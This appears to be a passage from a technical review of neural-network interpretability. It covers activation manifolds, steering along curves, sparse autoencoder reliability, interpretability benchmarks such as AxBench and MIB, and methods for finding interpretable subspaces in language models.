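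Steering also worked on two-dimensional surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model the words from a long random walk between neighbouring points. The model's states formed a surface that reflected the grid, and steering along one of the surface's coordinates changed the predicted column while leaving the row almost unchanged.

They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering the network's state along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering it in a straight line produced blurred frames and then a jump. These frames are more convincing than the 0.99 correlation between the two curves in this experiment. The correlation is weak evidence because the team calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activation vectors.

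*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a task whose correct answer is a probability distribution. Llama 3.2 1B was given lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the model's states formed a curve.

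The team then tried to shift the predicted mean from 300 to 500. Steering in a straight line towards the average state for 700 could move the mean to 500, but made the predictions much too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. A related method that derived its path from linear probes worked only between about 300 and 500, although the probes identified the mean with up to 99% accuracy.

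Leaving the manifold might also explain why strong steering damages a model's answers. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards attitudes such as power-seeking. Stronger steering increased the models' preference for answers with the target attitude, up to a limit, but made coherent, relevant answers less likely. They explain the damage by assuming that ordinary activity stays near a manifold and that later layers work less reliably away from it. Equations based on these assumptions fitted their data well, but they did not measure the manifold's shape.

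### From sufficiency to normal use

The steering results show that moving along these curves is enough to change the output in an orderly way. That is better evidence than a single learned direction provides, because the curves come from ordinary states and the researchers didn't choose them for their effect on the output. But Wurgaft and colleagues steered near the end of the network and grouped the states by answer. They acknowledge that they controlled outputs directly and didn't change intermediate steps in a calculation. Their curves may therefore describe how the model represents an answer it has already computed.

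The points between the averages also need separate evidence. A curve through seven weekday averages includes many states that ordinary questions may never produce, and the behaviour manifold fills the same gaps by interpolation. An orderly change from Tuesday to Wednesday doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that the weekday circle works as seven separate states.

A smooth path for steering also may not be the path the network takes on its own. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of a list of numbers from 300 to 700 partway through, Llama's predictions moved quickly to the new mean but became much more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model had left the curve that represents a standard deviation of 100, presumably reflecting uncertainty about the new numbers. Steering along that curve gives experimenters better control but doesn't reproduce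 how the model changes its own predictions.

Testing whether the network needs the subspace takes a different experiment, in which the researcher holds activity in the subspace fixed and leaves the rest alone, as Hawes and Nolan did with the sixth component. If the network still performs well, it may normally use that activity anyway, since Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that backup components can take over. If performance drops sharply, the researcher has to check that the fixed value was within the normal range, because otherwise the intervention itself may have caused the failure.

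In their study of line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues removed and swapped the model's character count, and also traced how attention heads compare the count with the line width. The two interventions alone would not have shown how the model normally uses the count.

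## What low dimension gives an interpreter

Suppose that a study has passed every test so far. The activity really is low-dimensional, the controls rule out the dataset and the estimator, and interventions show that the network uses the subspace. An interpreter still needs to get from there to an explanation of how the network does the task, which takes four steps:

1. A few coordinates locate every state the network visits.
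2. The coordinates have a meaning.
3. A rule describes how the network changes them.
4. The weights account for the rule, and the coordinates account for the output.

### From coordinates to an explanation

Each step can succeed and the next one fail. Suppose 100 units in a robot's network carry its position *a* and speed *b* as it moves along a track. Position and speed are uncorrelated, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the activity is

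*h* = *a*·*u* + *b*·*v*

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1. Two numbers locate every state, so the first step succeeds.

The variances along *u* and *v* are equal, so principal component analysis cannot distinguish them from any other perpendicular pair in the plane. It might return axes turned by 45 degrees, with coordinates (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. A robot with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 then has the same first coordinate, 0.71, as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The plane still contains all the information, but neither axis represents *a* or *b* alone. In two dimensions, an analyst can colour the plot by position and see which way to turn it. Fixing the axes in *d* dimensions takes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 angles, which is one for a plane but 91 for a 14-dimensional space. The analyst also has to know which variables to look for.

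Suppose the analyst finds *u* and *v*. The network might track the robot's position by adding up its speed over time, or it might get the position at each moment from a camera that sees landmarks. Either network would pass through the same states in the same order, because the robot's real position changes with its speed in both cases. An equation fitted to the recordings could therefore describe the robot's motion rather than the network's calculation. The analyst could distinguish the two networks by covering the camera, or by pushing the activity along *u* and seeing whether the displacement lasts.

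Suppose a network that controls a robot has a low-dimensional representation of the robot's position. If that representation persists, the network tracks position by adding up speeds. But the brakes might depend on a bumper sensor whose signal reaches the output by another route. The account of how the network tracks position would then be correct but wouldn't explain why the robot stops.

Much of the research completes only some of the four steps. An intrinsic dimension estimate gives the number of coordinates but doesn't identify them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing research between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information in activations, which provides meanings but no rule. GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but can rarely do weekday arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks comes closest to completing all four steps, because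 it traces the character count through to the model's prediction.

### What each tool preserves

Researchers have several tools for finding coordinates. Each is designed to preserve something different, and whatever it isn't designed to preserve can disappear without lowering its score. (Difference in means is the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a concept.)

| Tool | What it preserves | What it can lose |
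|---|---|---|
| Principal components | As much variance as possible in a given number of directions | Weak signals, and the meaning of individual axes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Most of each vector, using few active entries | Weak signals, and which entries belong together |
| Difference in means | The average change that accompanies a labelled concept | Anything the labels leave out |
| Linear probe | The ability to detect a labelled concept | How the concept changes the activity |
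| Distributed alignment search | The change in output that a proposed causal model predicts | Whether the network normally uses the direction |
| Small circuit fitted to activity and behaviour | The main activity and the chosen outputs | Anything those outputs don't depend on |

### Variance explained and loss recovered

Loss recovered, unlike variance explained, measures how well the model works when a reconstruction replaces the original activity. The researcher makes the replacement at one layer, lets the later layers run, and calculates the model's cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Aligned Training* (2026) defines the score as

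(*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H* − *H*₀)

Here *H* is the model's normal loss, *H*\* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and *H*₀ is its loss when those activations are set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than setting the activations to zero.

The two measures can disagree in either direction. A reconstruction of the earlier code *h* = 10*a*·*u* + *b*·*v* could explain 99% of the variance and still lose *b*. If no later layer used *a*, a reconstruction that dropped *u* would explain only 1% of the variance but do no damage.

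Loss recovered is closer to what an interpreter wants to know, but it can make a poor reconstruction look good because its baseline, setting a whole layer to zero, is so destructive. When Salfati kept 99.9% of the variance in several blocks of GPT-2, perplexity rose from 47 to 145, so the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose from 3.85 to 4.98. If zeroing the activity had left the model giving equal probability to each of its 50,257 tokens, *H*₀ would be 10.82 and the loss recovered would be 84%, even though perplexity had tripled. Reporting the increase in loss as well avoids this problem.

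A reconstruction of a layer's activations is easier to read than the original only if it is also sparse. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a full set of principal components reconstructs activations perfectly but uses about as many active components as the layer has units. When Delisle and Tan compared sparse autoencoders with principal components at 64 active entries each, the autoencoders reconstructed activations better but still missed 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant component.

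Delisle and Tan also tested other groups' dictionaries. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the typical share of variance missed was about twice as high outside the dominant component as overall. In the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the two shares were nearly equal. In Qwen Scope, the share outside was 99 times the overall share, but the difference almost vanished when they left out the roughly 0.8% of tokens with the most extreme activations. Qwen Scope's developers had also left out such tokens during training.

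Even if a reconstruction does little harm to a language model's performance, its parts may not be meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder kept its random starting weights. The partly random versions harmed the language model's performance only modestly more. When their random dictionary directions could move slightly during training, the results matched and sometimes beat those of fully trained autoencoders.

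Another common test is to remove one entry at a time and measure how much the model's loss increases. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders from different random starting points and compared the 50 entries whose removal increased the loss most. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of these 50 had no close match in another run, versus 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen entries.

This happens because several entries can jointly reconstruct the dominant component. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to (1.6, 0), which lies along the first axis. Removing one leaves the sideways part of the other uncancelled, which disturbs the model. Many other combinations would work as well, so each training run finds a different one. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top entries, they got 88–100% of the damage. An entry can therefore seem essential because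 of how the autoencoder happened to divide up a signal. Excluding entries aligned with the dominant component from the ranking raised the share with a match to 77.5–96%.

### Detecting and steering concepts

Benchmarks test more directly whether a tool's directions have the meanings researchers give them. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts per layer. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and use of the concept. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

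| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
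| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. One likely reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activity. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two units, while noise adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second unit from the first removes the noise, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But steering along those weights also lowers the second unit, which the concept leaves unchanged.

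Autoencoders detected concepts much better when labelled examples determined which entry to use. Many entries must therefore have had misleading labels, or another entry must have matched the concept better. Even then, the entries barely outperformed word counts. The test used only the first principal component of the passages that contained the concept, so it doesn't show how well a subspace of several components could detect the concept.

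Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated autoencoders. They relabelled autoencoder entries by matching each entry's activity to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these entries scored close to LoRA but below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably came from simpler concepts. The result shows that well-labelled entries can steer a model, but doesn't show that a typical entry can.

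### Locating a variable

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), uses patching to test whether a method can isolate one variable in a calculation. It compares the model's answers with those a causal model predicts. For units, principal components and autoencoder entries, a trained mask selects which to patch. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over layers.

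| Variable | Model | Distributed alignment search | Units | Principal components | Autoencoder entries | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | Gemma 2 | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Position of the right option in a science question | Llama 3.1 | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Carrying the one in addition | Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search usually did best, as expected, since it was the only method that learns directions for the variable being tested. Principal components and autoencoder entries generally separated these variables no more cleanly than individual units did. No method found convincing evidence of a variable for carrying the one. The models may not have such a variable, or they may store it nonlinearly.

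Methods that allow for curvature have done better. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own few directions of variation. On the benchmark's multiple-choice task, it beat autoencoders by up to 15 percentage points. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods also brought substantial improvements in a competition based on the same benchmark.

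### Finding subspaces without labels

The robot's analyst could use labels to work out how to rotate the axes, but only for variables they had already thought of. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for the variables without using labels. They assume that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under", so the possible previous words can share one subspace, perpendicular to the subspaces for other variables.

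One method rotates the activation space and groups the new axes into blocks, then adjusts the rotation so that each point's nearest neighbour within each block is as close as possible. To see why this works, suppose two independent variables each take ten values. If each variable has its own block, the points in a block fall in only ten places, so their nearest neighbours are very close. If a block mixes the two variables, its points can fall in 100 places, and their nearest neighbours are typically farther away. The method starts with small blocks and merges any two that still share too much information.

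Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 with five pieces of information that earlier research had located, such as the previous token and the position of a repeated name. They patched one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over the subspaces) to nearly 1 (all in one). The method averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for groups of similar autoencoder entries, at most 0.38 for blocks of principal components and 0.21 for random blocks. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Huang and Hahn chose its settings using the same tests. Before they adjusted for the subspaces' size or variance, the autoencoder groups scored higher on two of the five.

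One experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B used prompts that contradict facts the model had learned, such as a claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Asked to complete the sentence again, the model can answer "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from memory. One 256-dimensional subspace affected only the use of memory, and a 64-dimensional one affected only the use of the prompt. A subspace can therefore have a role that a person can describe even if it has many dimensions, so an interpreter may not need low dimension to identify that role.

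Because the subspaces are the same for every input, researchers could use the weights to work out which ones each attention head reads from and writes to. This analysis would help with the fourth step, but Huang and Hahn only propose it. Their blocks start at 32 dimensions, so the method could miss small variables such as sentiment. They also couldn't interpret some of the subspaces it found.

### Separating straight features from curved ones

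Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, divide each activation vector according to the shape of the manifold around it. The tangent space at a point contains the directions in which the activity can move while staying on the manifold. Suppose the activity is the sum of a feature with strength 3 along the direction *z* and a point on a circle of radius 1 in a plane perpendicular to *z*:

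*h* = 3*z* + (cos θ, sin θ)

1. Changing the feature's strength moves the activity along *z*, so *z* is a tangent direction.
2. Changing θ moves the activity along (−sin θ, cos θ), which is the other tangent direction.
3. The circular part, (cos θ, sin θ), is perpendicular to both. The tangent part of *h* is therefore 3*z*, and the perpendicular part is the point on the circle.

The split doesn't require knowing the features in advance, but it is exact only for circles and spheres centred on the origin. For other curves, some of the activity falls in the tangent part.

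Mackey and colleagues tested it on a small network that had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53, and also reconstruct a list of eight numbers, at most two of them nonzero. The network used two circles for the addition, which took up four dimensions, and eight other dimensions for the list. When the researchers kept only the tangent part of the activity, the network reconstructed the list almost perfectly, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the perpendicular part, it added perfectly but reconstructed the list badly. The network had 16 dimensions, enough to keep the two tasks separate. A language model has many more features and may not be able to keep its tasks separate in this way.

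They then applied the split to three language models and looked for words related to the model's intermediate steps, such as an unstated fact or the rhyme for the next line of a poem. They used the Jacobian lens to read these words from a layer. It multiplies the layer's state by the average sensitivity of the last layer to changes in that state, then converts the result into a score for each word. The table gives the expected word's typical rank, averaged over six sets of tests, where 1 is best.

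| Model | Whole state | Tangent part | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

Most of what the lens could read was in the tangent part, which often gave better results than the whole state. One would expect this if most readable features lie along straight directions, although a linear lens may also be better at reading such features. For arithmetic, however, the perpendicular part gave better results than the whole state in OLMo, and either part alone gave worse results than the whole state in Llama, which fits the evidence that models represent some numbers on curves. The results for OLMo are less certain because two ways of estimating its tangent space gave almost unrelated answers.

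The lens uses average sensitivities in every direction, including directions off the manifold, where the activity doesn't normally move. When Mackey and colleagues rebuilt the lens from tangent directions alone, it worked much worse, while a version built from the perpendicular directions kept much of the original's ability. Tangent directions vary from point to point, so their contributions partly cancel in the average, especially in later layers. A model's ordinary behaviour doesn't fully determine how it would respond away from the manifold, so such a readout shouldn't be the only way of monitoring what the model is computing.

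### What to look for

An interpreter who expects low-dimensional dynamics should look for a few variables and an equation that governs them, then check the equation against the weights. This is most likely to work for a recurrent network on a simple task. Running the network with only those variables shows how much of its behaviour they explain. In Hawes and Nolan's navigation task, they explained much less than the plots suggested.

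If the code is high-dimensional, there may be no short list of axes. An interpreter would then do better to start from the readout and ask what the next stage extracts, how accurately, and from which directions, including weak ones. Huang and Hahn's 256-dimensional subspace suggests that the answer can still be simple to describe.

If activations are sparse sums, the interpreter should look for a dictionary and the few entries active on each input. An entry deserves more trust if it also appears in a dictionary trained from a different starting point, and if steering with it has the effect expected from its label. The interpreter should also check which other entries tend to be active or inactive along with it, since an entry for one year or one range of character counts may be part of a curve.
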